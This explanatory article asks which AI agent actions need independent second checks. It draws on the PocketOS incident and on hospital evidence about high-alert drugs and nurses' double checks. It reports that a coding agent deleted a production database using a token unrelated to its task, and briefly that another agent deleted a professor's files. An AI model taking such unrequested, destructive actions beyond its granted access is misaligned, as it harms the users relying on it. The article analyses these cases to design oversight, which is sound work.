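# Which Autonomous Agent Actions Should Require Independent Second Verification

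## What a second check on an agent's action is

A second check, or second verification, is a review of a proposed action, before it takes effect, by a party other than the one proposing it. Hospitals have used second checks for decades. One nurse prepares a dangerous drug, and a colleague checks it before the patient receives it. The practice now matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions through software tools, often many in a row. Agents send messages, move money, change records and delete data. Someone has to decide which of these actions should wait for a second check, because checks can catch mistakes before they take effect but also take time and attention.

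### The PocketOS deletion

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS on April 24, 2026. PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing routine work in staging, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of cloud storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a key to an online service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS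 had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single delete request, and nine seconds later the live database and the backups stored with it were gone.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

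PocketOS got all its data back because Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, according to Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also described the data as restored "apparently in full". So PocketOS probably lost no data permanently, and the harm was the disruption. But on the Saturday nobody knew the data would be recovered, and PocketOS had not known it could count on those backups.

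No one but the agent looked at the request before it ran. Railway's API, which programs use to send Railway instructions, handled the request the same way it would have handled one from an engineer's script. The API deleted the volume immediately, whereas a person deleting it through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

### Between proposal and effect

A language model produces text, and other software acts on it. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) defines an agent as a program in which a large language model chooses what to do next, and a tool call as a request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a search phrase and a limit on the number of results. Each call is a single request to a program, such as "send this email" or "delete this table". The call is only a proposal until the program carries it out, so a check can take place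 at any point between the request and its execution.

Shaw lists four common positions for a checker. A wrapper around each tool can sit inside the agent's own program. A hook, a small program that a coding agent runs before every tool call, can do the same job from just outside the agent's program. A gateway can stand in front of a server that offers tools to the agent, and a proxy can inspect outgoing web requests. The position limits what information a checker has. The wrapper has access to all the arguments but not the network destination, while the proxy has access to the destination and the body of the request but not the tool's definition.

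The position also determines whether the call reaches the checker at all. PocketOS's agent called Railway's API directly, using a general command for sending web requests, so the request would have bypassed a gateway in front of Railway's own tool server. A hook on the agent's commands or a proxy able to read the request's contents could have held it. Railway could have held it too, and since the incident it has done something similar by waiting 48 hours before making any deletion through the API permanent.

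Shaw built a checking system called Oathpost and sent the same test calls through all four positions. In 1,865 comparisons, the gateway, the proxy and the hook reached the same decision as the wrapper. But the hook never consulted the policy about five test calls that contained a whole number of 2^53 or more. When a check gives no usable answer, a system that "fails closed" refuses the call, and one that "fails open" lets it run. Oathpost failed open by default, and under that setting such a call ran and a counter of missing records went up by one. This is one author's test of one system, so the bug may not exist elsewhere, but anyone who installs a check has to choose between failing open and failing closed.

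A check can end in three ways, which Shaw (2026) labels allow, deny and require approval in *No Decision Without a Record*. The last means that a person must agree first. A person or another AI model can do the checking, and simple rules can handle the easy part. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes a component that combines rules with models. Its rules catch malformed calls, which name nonexistent tools, omit required parameters or contain values of the wrong type. Its AI judges then assess whether the agent picked a suitable function, invented a value or skipped a necessary earlier step. PocketOS's delete request was well formed, so the rules would have passed it. The judges could have flagged it, because nobody had asked for a deletion.

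Whether a second reviewer would have caught the error depends on what the reviewer could look up. In an experiment in *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), the researchers paused an agent's proposed tool calls on a simulated phone and, with probability one half, sent them to a separate reviewer model before they ran. The reviewer saw the conversation, the proposed calls and the rules of the tools, but it could not run tools or see the phone's hidden state. It could approve the calls or replace them with one different call or a reply to the user. At PocketOS, a reviewer with the same access would have seen an instruction to delete a volume whose name was a meaningless string of characters. It might have objected that the task did not call for deleting anything, but it could not have known that the volume held the live database.

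### Permission, self-review, monitoring and records

Four other safeguards often pass for a second check. All four are useful, and PocketOS had some version of most of them.

Permission determines whether an agent may use a tool at all. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, treats permission and confirmation as separate duties. Its specification requires servers that offer tools to control access, but only recommends that the software on the agent's side ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. Permission is usually a standing rule, set before anyone knows what the task will be. The distinction between permission and confirmation is less clear when a rule inspects arguments, for example by capping a search at 100 results, but even then the rule's author wrote it without knowing the specific task.

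In the PocketOS case, the token could delete volumes, although nobody at the company had meant the agent to have that power. Crane and Railway disagree about why it did. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. Either way, a token restricted to web domains would have prevented the deletion more simply than any checker. Restricting permissions doesn't solve the problem when the task itself requires the dangerous power. An agent cannot renumber pages, for example, without permission to change the files they are in. In November 2026, the law professor William Baude warned that Claude, asked to renumber pages, had deleted a year of his lecture notes and his current syllabus, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally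 deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He recovered the files through Dropbox.

Self-review means asking the agent that proposed an action to check it. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the rules it had broken, including an instruction never to run destructive commands that the user had not requested. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent made the call, though many readers took it as a confession. As Live Science pointed out, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far. The explanation also can't show that a review beforehand would have failed, because nobody asked for one. There is still reason to doubt that self-review would have helped, because the agent would have reread its plan with the same wrong belief about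 which volume it was deleting. A second party need not share that belief, and its check is most useful when it reaches a conclusion without hearing the first party's answer.

The same reasoning applies to confirmation boxes. Making the user type "DELETE" helps stop people from deleting something by accident, but an agent that can send the request can also type the word. Crane asked for confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as an approval by text message, which would bring in a second party.

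Monitoring means watching actions while they run or after they have run. Shaw's system can apply the same rules in two modes. In "enforce" mode, a call waits for the decision and runs only if the answer is allow. In "observe" mode, the system reaches the same decision and records it, but the call runs regardless. Only enforce mode is a second check. Monitoring is useful when harm builds up over many calls, because someone can stop the later ones. At PocketOS, Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken a single call and nine seconds. With the 48-hour delay that Railway has since added, the same alert would have come in plenty of time.

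Audit records help people find out later what happened and on whose authority, but even excellent records can fail to prevent anything. Crane was able to publish the exact command that deleted his database. Records can also lose entries without detection. In Shaw's example, an agent refunds $450 with the system's approval, and moments later a crash erases the last few seconds of the log. The log still passes its test for tampering because it is merely shorter. When Shaw set a database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, crashes lost seven decisions this way, and the test detected none of the losses. An entry marked "allowed" also does not prove that the action took place. Across 155,946 requests sent while parts of the system were failing, the log recorded 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer and another 4,548 that arrived after the requesting software had stopped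 waiting.

### Measuring a check

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 tool calls in a week, and 20 of them are wrong. A checker examines every call. It stops 15 of the wrong ones and mistakenly stops 49 of the 980 correct ones.

The detection rate is the share of wrong actions that the check catches, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The miss rate is the remainder, 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct actions that the check wrongly stops, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Before the check, 2% of the agent's actions are wrong. Of the 936 actions that pass the check, 5 are wrong, or about 0.5%.

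A checker that stops every call detects every error, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. In the example, 49 of the 64 calls the checker stops are correct, roughly three in four. If the agent improves until only 2 calls in 1,000 are wrong, and the checker's rates stay the same, whoever handles the stopped calls will get about 50 correct ones for every one or two wrong ones.

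The rates also weight every error equally, so a checker that catches 19 misspelled emails but misses one database deletion has a detection rate of 95%.

### The nurse's check

In a hospital, a physician prescribes a drug, a pharmacy dispenses it and a nurse administers it. *Medication-related adverse events in health care* reports errors in about 7% of prescriptions and in 19.1% of the opportunities for error during administration. Administration errors are the least likely to be discovered before they reach the patient, according to *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals*, and *An urban medical system's exploratory study of medication errors* describes nurses as the "final barrier" between the drug and the patient. In the hospital department that *Medication Errors in a Swiss Cardiovascular Surgery Department* covers, nurses proofread each prescription, and a nurse who finds an error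 has to take it up with the physician who wrote the prescription.

The moment before the injection closely resembles the moment before a tool call runs. Someone with authority has ordered the drug, so permission is settled, but the order may still be wrong for this patient, or the syringe may not match the order. Stopping takes a few minutes, whereas a drug often can't be removed once it is in the bloodstream. A nurse who doubts the order can go ahead, refuse or refer the matter to someone else, as can a checker of tool calls. But agents work faster than people and take more steps, as Abdelwahab notes of those that use Railway, so a routine that suits a hospital ward could overwhelm anyone who had to apply it to every call.

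Many hospitals require a second nurse's check only for high-alert drugs, which carry a heightened risk of serious harm when used in error. Anyone who deploys an agent similarly has to decide which of its actions need a second check, and what kind of check catches enough errors to be worth the delay.

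## How hospitals decide which drugs are high-alert

Hospitals in many countries base their high-alert lists on one from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit. ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) defines a high-alert drug by how badly an error with it could hurt a patient, whether or not such errors are more common than errors with other drugs.

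### Harm, not frequency

ISMP's high-alert list includes intravenous norepinephrine, which raises dangerously low blood pressure, but not the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen). A ranking by number of error reports would have put paracetamol first in the data from Finnish hospitals between July 2016 and July 2017. *The Risks and Outcomes Resulting From Medication Errors* (Laatikainen, Sneck and Turpeinen, 2020) found 95 reports involving the paracetamol brand Panadol and 53 involving norepinephrine. Supervisors had rated the risk in each report, and of the 15 medicines compared, only norepinephrine had significantly higher odds of a moderate or severe rating (odds ratio 2.43). These counts aren't error rates, though. Nurses give far more paracetamol than norepinephrine, so any single dose of norepinephrine may well be more likely to go wrong.

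Tranexamic acid, a drug that controls bleeding, is a more extreme case. It is meant to be injected into a vein, but it is a potent nerve poison if injected into the fluid around the spinal cord. WHO's *Risk of medication errors with tranexamic acid injection* (2022) put the mortality of such spinal injections at 50%. It also cited a 2019 review that had found only 21 reported cases, so any list based on how often errors occur would omit the drug.

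Errors involving drugs on ISMP's list do seem to be more harmful than other medication errors. In *Medication errors related to high-alert medications in a paediatric university hospital*, Kuitunen, Saksa and colleagues (2023) found that 743 of 2,132 error reports at a children's hospital in Helsinki from 2018 to 2020 involved drugs on the list. Those reports were more likely than the rest to describe harm and to carry the highest risk ratings. Staff assigned the ratings themselves, and a drug's reputation may have influenced the ratings.

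Most reported errors with high-alert drugs do no harm. PSQH's *High-Alert Medications* (2009) analyzed 443,683 errors that US health care facilities had reported between 2006 and 2008. Twenty drugs from ISMP's list accounted for 7% of them. About 93% of the errors with those drugs harmed nobody, although in 23% staff had to monitor the patient or step in to prevent harm. The risk depends on the type of error as well as the drug. For example, a tenfold overdose of insulin is much more likely to kill someone than a late dose.

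Many entries on the list are specific because the danger comes from a particular error with a particular drug. The 2018 edition included sterile water for injection only in containers of 100 mL or more, and some oral sedatives only for children. It also singled out a concentrated form of insulin, even though all injected insulin was already on the list.

### How ISMP makes the list

ISMP published its first list, of six drugs, in 1989. By 2018 the list had grown to about 20 classes of drugs and a dozen individual ones. When ISMP released the 2024 edition, it said all six original drugs were still on the list.

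To decide which drugs are high-alert, ISMP starts with the errors that practitioners report to its national reporting program (ISMP, 2018). It adds harmful errors from the medical literature, studies of which drugs are most often involved in harmful errors, and advice from practitioners and safety experts. In June and July 2018, ISMP also surveyed practitioners about which drugs they considered high-alert. Its clinical staff and advisory board then reviewed the candidates. ISMP describes no score or cut-off, and calls the result the "collective thinking of all who provided input".

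In a 2023 survey for the 2024 edition of ISMP's list, 100 pharmacists, nurses, technicians and others judged whether each drug on the 2018 list still belonged and commented on possible additions, according to NABP, the association of US pharmacy boards. ISMP's page still lists the 2024 edition as current. Local lists can cover new drugs between editions. Health PEI (2026), the health authority of Canada's Prince Edward Island, tells staff to treat any new drug in a listed class as high-alert until the list is updated.

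This method can't establish error rates, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how many errors go unreported or how many doses were given correctly. A survey of opinion also partly measures what practitioners have heard about. ISMP's Shannon Bertagnoli was pleased that more respondents in 2023 recognized potassium phosphate and oxytocin as high-alert, but both drugs had been on the list for years and were no more dangerous than before. Still, a method based on error rates would need far more data, and for a rare and lethal error, most of that data would be deaths.

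### Tranexamic acid

Injected tranexamic acid was the main addition to ISMP's high-alert list in 2024. *ISMP's List of High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (AHRQ PSNet, 2024) attributes the decision to survey results, error reports and expert review.

Surgical teams often need both a spinal anesthetic and tranexamic acid in the same operation, such as a knee or hip replacement. An anesthesiologist may inject a local anesthetic such as bupivacaine into the spinal fluid to numb the lower body, while the patient gets tranexamic acid through a vein to limit bleeding. Both drugs can come in vials with blue caps, and if staff store the vials upright in a drawer, someone looking down sees only the caps. A person who picks up the wrong vial then injects tranexamic acid into the spinal fluid, which is both a wrong-drug and a wrong-route error.

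ISMP's *Dangerous Wrong-Route Errors with Tranexamic Acid* described a patient awaiting knee surgery who received tranexamic acid instead of bupivacaine. The anesthesiologist realized the mistake immediately, but the patient was already starting to have seizures and later recovered. Another patient, who was having a hip replacement, survived but had seizures and extreme pain from inflammation around the spinal cord. The usual estimate that about half of patients die presumably rests on reported cases, and if hospitals report deaths more readily than recoveries, the true figure is lower. Even a much lower figure would justify putting the drug on the high-alert list.

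Researchers described the drug's toxicity in spinal fluid in 1980, long before ISMP listed it. ISMP first warned about mix-ups in November 2015, and again in 2019 and 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its own warning in December 2020. A hospital that waited for ISMP to list the drug would have acted more than eight years after ISMP's first alert.

### Why a listed drug may not need a double check

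The list identifies which drugs need special safeguards, and a double check is only one of them. In an independent double check, the second person doesn't know the first person's result. ISMP says these checks caught up to 95% of errors in some studies, but its *Independent Double Checks* advises against requiring one for every high-alert drug. Checks take time, and nurses who have too many of them tend to do them superficially. ISMP expects a few well-placed checks to catch more errors than many hurried ones.

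It recommends that hospitals assess four things before they require a check. They should identify the drugs and tasks where an error would do the greatest harm, and state what the check is supposed to catch and what the checker has to verify to catch it. They should also ask whether a check is the best way to catch that error, and count the safeguards that already cover the same risk.

The best check often depends on which error a hospital wants to catch. To catch a wrong drug, dose or patient, ISMP prefers a barcode scan at the bedside because it is more reliable than a check by a colleague. A second nurse at the bedside may be the best option for catching an incorrectly programmed infusion pump or a wrong line connection. A policy that only tells nurses to "double-check heparin" doesn't specify which of these errors the second nurse should look for.

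ISMP illustrates the fourth consideration with chemotherapy. Doctors often set the dose by the patient's body surface area, calculated from height and weight. Suppose a hospital requires a nurse to recalculate the area before giving the drug, even though the prescriber and the electronic record have already calculated it, a nurse practitioner has confirmed it, and several pharmacists have independently checked it. Nobody has verified that the drug is due. Chemotherapy runs in cycles, with particular drugs on particular days, so a correctly calculated dose can still be given on the wrong day. ISMP advises checking the cycle and day instead, preferably earlier, in the pharmacy.

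A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of check can matter. Suppose that out of 10,000 orders, 2 still have the wrong body surface area after all the earlier calculations, and 20 have the wrong cycle or day. A checker who catches 80% of the errors she looks for will stop one or two by recalculating the area and 16 by comparing the orders with the treatment schedule.

Hospitals may find it hard to remove a check. ISMP warns that staff tend to think the checks on their own unit are exactly right and resist losing one. It suggests explaining the other safeguards to them first.

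### The ranking of safeguards

In early 2026 ISMP restated its ranking of safeguards, which it calls a hierarchy of effectiveness. Human double checks are in the middle.

| Level | Kind of safeguard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Forcing functions | Syringes for spinal drugs that cannot connect to intravenous tubing |
| High | Barriers and fail-safes | Locked compartments in drug cabinets |
| High | Automation | Barcode scanning before a nurse gives a drug |
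| Medium | Standardization | One standard concentration for a drug |
| Medium | Redundancies | An independent double check for a specific high-alert drug |
| Medium | Warnings and checklists | An infusion pump alert when a dose exceeds the normal limit |
| Low | Rules and policies | A rule that two pharmacy staff check every children's preparation |
| Low | Education and reminders | Telling staff to read the label and not to rush |

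The order follows from how much each safeguard depends on people staying alert. A syringe that doesn't fit can prevent an error that a tired colleague might miss. ISMP bases the ranking on human factors engineering, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures, and gives no measured detection rates for the levels. Double checks appear twice, as a redundancy and as a rule, which makes some sense because staff can easily skip a check that exists only in a policy document.

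Hospitals tend to choose controls near the bottom of such rankings. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, four clinical teams looked for hazards in their own work and proposed 42 controls. Thirty-five were administrative measures, such as clearer roles or more senior staff on the ward, which the study's ranking classes as weak. One of the stronger proposals was prescribing software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it.

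The cancer drug vincristine shows how useful a barrier can be. It should be injected into a vein and is usually fatal if injected into spinal fluid. Some patients also need other drugs, such as methotrexate, injected into their spinal fluid, and when both arrive in syringes, a doctor can pick up the wrong one. ISMP (2024) counted more than 130 cases worldwide of vincristine given by the wrong route. To prevent this error, a second checker would have to notice every time that a drug correctly prescribed for the patient was about to be injected into the wrong place.

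ISMP recommends that the pharmacy dilute vincristine in a small bag, typically 25 mL for a child or 50 mL for an adult. That is too much fluid to inject into the spine, which makes giving the drug there by mistake very hard. ISMP knows of no case in which anyone gave vincristine into the spine from such a bag. A lack of reports is weaker evidence than a count of every dose, but the physical obstacle makes it believable that the bags prevent the error. In 2020 the FDA removed syringe administration from the drug's instructions.

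With barcode scanning, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and a computer compares both with the order. Errors are still possible. The system can't tell whether the doctor should have ordered that drug, and people find ways around it. Some nurses scan a "proxy", such as a barcode image from the internet, instead of the product. In ISMP's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals*, which had 93 respondents, only 53% said their hospital had fully put in place steps to avoid this. Some staff also take the scanner's beep as approval, when it may mean only that the scanner has read the code.

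The advice on tranexamic acid now follows the same thinking. *Preventing Wrong Drug-Wrong Route Errors Involving Tranexamic Acid and Local Anesthetics* (2025), a joint statement by ISMP and the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, called education and double checks "insufficient on their own". It recommends that hospitals replace tranexamic acid vials in surgical areas with premixed intravenous bags, scan barcodes, and use special connectors that keep intravenous drugs out of spinal lines. In the survey results that ISMP (2024) published that June, only 35% of hospitals had fully adopted barcode checks in surgical and obstetric areas, and 42% had not adopted the premixed bags at all.

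### Lists without safeguards

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires each one to define its own high-alert drugs. A hospital can meet this requirement by copying ISMP's list into a policy, without changing anything on the wards. *Your high-alert medication list* (AHRQ PSNet, 2018) summarizes a 2013 article in which ISMP called such lists "relatively useless" without measures to reduce the risk and urged hospitals to review and update their lists regularly. ISMP's best practices for 2024–2025 still described some hospitals as having neither a well-reasoned list nor a robust way of managing the drugs on it. Their efforts often amounted to warning labels, training and appeals to staff to be vigilant.

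Under those best practices, a hospital should have safeguards for every drug on its list at each stage, from prescribing to monitoring the patient afterwards. It should combine labels and training with stronger measures, and collect data on whether the measures work. One of the 15 practices in the 2026–2027 edition still covers high-alert drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety* reports that one of the edition's three new practices concerns barcode scanning, including an end to proxy codes.

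In the 2024–2025 edition, ISMP tells hospitals to limit double checks by a second nurse to the high-alert drugs with the greatest risk of error in their own organization. Its examples are chemotherapy, opioid infusions, intravenous insulin and heparin. This risk is an additional criterion, since ISMP's definition of a high-alert drug does not consider how often errors occur.

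## What trials of double checks in hospitals found

When ISMP advises using double checks sparingly, it assumes that they catch errors if nurses do them properly. It estimates that they catch up to 95% of errors, based on a table of studies published between 1998 and 2018. ISMP calculated that, at that rate, a double check would reduce an error rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 200.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

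In a 1998 study of pharmacy dispensing, an independent second check caught 95% of errors, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. In a 2001 study, researchers planted errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. Checkers again found 95% of the errors, regardless of their workload or time on shift.

ISMP's calculation works only if a nurse on a ward catches as large a share of errors as a pharmacy checker, which is doubtful. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) points out that many pharmacies put finished items in a separate area for checking. The checker therefore sees them later, without the person who prepared them. A nurse usually checks with that person beside her and a patient waiting. The studies in ISMP's table that are closer to the bedside had more mixed results. The share of errors caught was 58% in a review of errors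 during anesthesia, and in simulations it ranged from 15% to 100% depending on the error and the checklist.

Alsulami and colleagues found only one randomized trial on real wards, from 1992. It ran for 46 weeks on three wards for elderly patients in Australia. Two wards switched halfway through between checking by one nurse and checking by two, in opposite orders, while the third used two nurses throughout. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The difference was statistically significant, but with only three wards, a change in staff or patients on one of them could have affected the result. Using one nurse saved 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, so using two took about 20 extra hours for each error avoided. It was unclear whether patients were any better off.

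### The 2019 review and ISMP's reply

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, covered 13 studies. Ten were observational, two were randomized trials and one was a randomized simulation. The reviewers rated only three of the 13 as good quality. One of those linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 looked at harm to patients. The reviewers found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm.

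ISMP's response a month later, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, counted both of the good-quality studies of effectiveness as positive. It also pointed out that all seven studies that compared error rates found fewer errors with double checks. Some of the same reviewers later saw no evidence of an effect in three of the five weaker studies. Both counts can be right, because a study with few errors can find a reduction too small to distinguish from chance.

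One of the two good-quality studies followed 32 nurses in a Finnish hospital through 1,058 doses. The odds of an error were 56% lower for double-checked doses (odds ratio 0.44). ISMP described the checks as independent, but researchers from the review team wrote that the study had not defined them.

ISMP and the reviewers also drew different conclusions from the lack of data on harm. Koyama and colleagues reasoned that few errors hurt anyone, so even a large reduction in errors might prevent little harm. ISMP replied that this doesn't apply to the drugs for which it recommends double checks, because errors with those drugs are far more dangerous. The objection is fair, but only two of the 13 studies restricted double checks to such drugs.

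### Simulations with planted errors

The second good-quality study was a simulation, and it seems to be the one that the reviewers and ISMP read differently. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to use single or double checks while treating a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The two planted errors were a wrong vial and a wrong dose for the patient's weight.

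All of the double-check group noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-check group. For the wrong dose, the figures were 33% (7 of 21 pairs) and 9% (2 of 22). If double checks made no difference, a gap in dose detection at least that large would occur about 7% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that a second nurse helps catch a wrong vial, but weak evidence that a second nurse helps catch a wrong dose. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but has to redo the calculation to spot a wrong dose.

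Four of the 22 pairs in the single-check group double-checked anyway, which probably reduced the measured difference between the groups. In some of the double-check pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had raised a concern, or hurried her.

Double checks also did better in a smaller simulation at a UK children's hospital. The 21 nurses caught 49 of 76 planted problems (64%) working alone and 37 of 42 (88%) working in pairs. The problems included faulty prescriptions and drugs the patient should not have had. Both methods took about the same time, which is unusual in this research.

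Researchers plant the errors in a simulation, so they can count the missed ones exactly. But nurses who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they would on a ward.

### What nurses do on real wards

Johanna Westbrook, a researcher at Macquarie University and a co-author of the Koyama review, led a study of how nurses check drugs in practice. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) summarizes the results. In 2016 trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital and recorded 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors.

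Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 (1.0%). For 3,296 (92.5%) they did a primed check, in which one nurse gave a second nurse information about what the second nurse was supposed to verify. The remaining 231 doses (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none. The policy explained in detail what an independent check was and included a flow chart, so unclear instructions probably don't explain why independent checks were so rare.

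The double checks made no clear difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they double-checked and 71 when they didn't. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). That range includes both a worthwhile reduction in errors and a small increase. The comparison group was small, and it was unusual because it contained only doses for which nurses had broken the rules. The result applies to primed checks, because the 36 independent checks were too few to analyze separately.

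The error rates look alarming because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine* found that 11–13% of errors were potentially moderate to serious, with or without a double check.

Double checks seemed to work better when nurses chose to do them. Double checks were optional for 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk drugs such as creams and vitamins, and nurses double-checked 416 of them. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without (adjusted odds ratio 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Most of the difference was in wrong-dose errors. Independence can't explain the lower error rate, because only seven of the 416 checks were independent.

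One plausible explanation is that a nurse who asks for help voluntarily has a specific doubt. She can tell her colleague which calculation worries her, and the colleague has a reason to take the request seriously. When policy requires a check of nearly every dose, a request gives the colleague no reason to suspect a particular error.

Confounding could also explain the result. Nurses were more likely to choose a double check when they were not multitasking and after six in the evening. A nurse who has time to find a colleague also has time to prepare the drug carefully, so the calmer conditions, rather than the checks, may have prevented the errors. The researchers adjusted for many differences, but it is hard to measure how rushed a nurse is. The bias could also run the other way, because nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check. If they asked about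 the doses they found hardest, the voluntary checks prevented more errors than the figures suggest.

### What happened when one unit stopped

A US children's hospital tested ending mandatory double checks of high-risk drugs in its 24-bed intensive care unit. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024) reports that Leah Konwinski and her colleagues tried this after four projects at the hospital to make nurses follow the double-check procedure more closely. None of the projects had reduced the number of reported medication errors.

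The researchers reviewed 37,968 doses given to 4,417 children over 40 months, before and after the change. They found no significant difference in reported errors, deaths or length of stay. A dose took 9.7 minutes to give with a double check and 1.94 minutes with a single check. The share of nurses who favored single checks rose from 59% to 94%.

The hospital's computers may have made the second nurse less necessary. They probably did most of the dose calculations, according to Patient Safety Solutions, and barcode scanning did part of the second nurse's job. Nurses could still ask a colleague to check a dose when they had a question. So the result doesn't show that a hospital without these safeguards could safely stop requiring a second nurse.

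A more serious weakness is that the study relied on reported errors. Somebody has to notice an error before reporting it, and a second nurse is one of the people who might notice. Suppose a unit makes 100 errors with double checks and staff report 10% of them. If ending the checks raises errors to 125 but lowers the share reported to 8%, the unit will still have 10 reports.

The number of errors a hospital unit reports can be a misleading measure of how many it makes, as an Italian survey shows. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues (2026) asked 89 units how many medication errors they had in a year. Units with an electronic system for reporting errors had almost five times the odds of reporting five or more, presumably because they were better at recording errors, not because the software caused them. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert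 drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. Checking fewer drugs could let more errors through, but the units with selective checks could equally be noticing and reporting more of their errors. Massenzi and colleagues suggest that selective checks detect errors better.

Deaths and length of stay don't depend on reporting, but they are too crude to show whether double checks prevent rare, serious harm. Suppose 1 dose in 10,000 causes serious harm through an error, and double checks halve that rate. A trial would need roughly 470,000 doses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The intensive care study had fewer than 38,000 doses in total, so it could have missed a reduction in serious harm to a few children.

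### The 2026 randomized trial

In March 2026 Westbrook's team published a randomized trial of independent double checks, a simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour sessions, two nurses gave sets of drugs that contained planted errors, using single checks for some sets and independent double checks for others. The researchers randomized the order of the methods and the sets of drugs. Because the same nurses used both methods, differences between nurses could not explain the result, whereas they might have on the Sydney wards. The nurses also did their double checks independently, which nurses on those wards almost never did.

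Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to catch an error. They caught 66.3% with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks, so the second nurse reduced the share of missed errors by a third, from about 34% to 22%. The reduction would have been larger if each nurse had caught as many errors as a nurse working alone and their misses had been unrelated. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher with double checks (confidence interval 1% to 21%).

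The benefit depended on experience:

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01–1.21) |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86–1.11) |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) |

Double checks helped experienced nurses a lot but didn't help less experienced nurses. Less experienced nurses also did better than senior nurses when checking alone. The trial doesn't explain this surprising result. Junior nurses may follow the steps more literally because the task is less familiar, while senior nurses may rely on habit. Each group is smaller than the whole sample, so its figures are less certain, but the confidence intervals for the two ratios barely overlap.

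The trial also measured social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when other people share it. The researchers compared how well nurses did when checking alone and when checking first of two. In both cases nobody had checked the drugs yet, so the main difference was that the first of two checkers knew a colleague would check after her.

Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors alone than as first checkers. If that ratio applies to the 73% they detected alone, they caught about 58% when they knew a second nurse would check after them. The second check raised the total to 67%, no better than one of these nurses working alone. Across all the nurses, Westbrook puts the decline at 10%. This must be the decline in each nurse's own detection rate, since pairs caught more errors than single nurses did.

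Researchers have seen the same behavior outside hospitals. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments in which people monitored automated systems. In two aviation studies, teams of two detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In simulated chemical plants, people verified fewer of the automation's decisions when they worked in a team. In one of these experiments, two people together verified about as many decisions as one person alone. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies from industries such as aviation and chemical processing and found no improvement in error detection with two people.

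Planted errors were common in the nurses' trial, with more than one chance to catch an error for every two doses. Nurses might become less careful on a ward where serious errors are rare, and a two-hour simulation can't show how checks change after months of routine. The trial also compared independent double checks only with single checks, not with primed double checks. It is therefore good evidence that a second independent check can help, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from independence.

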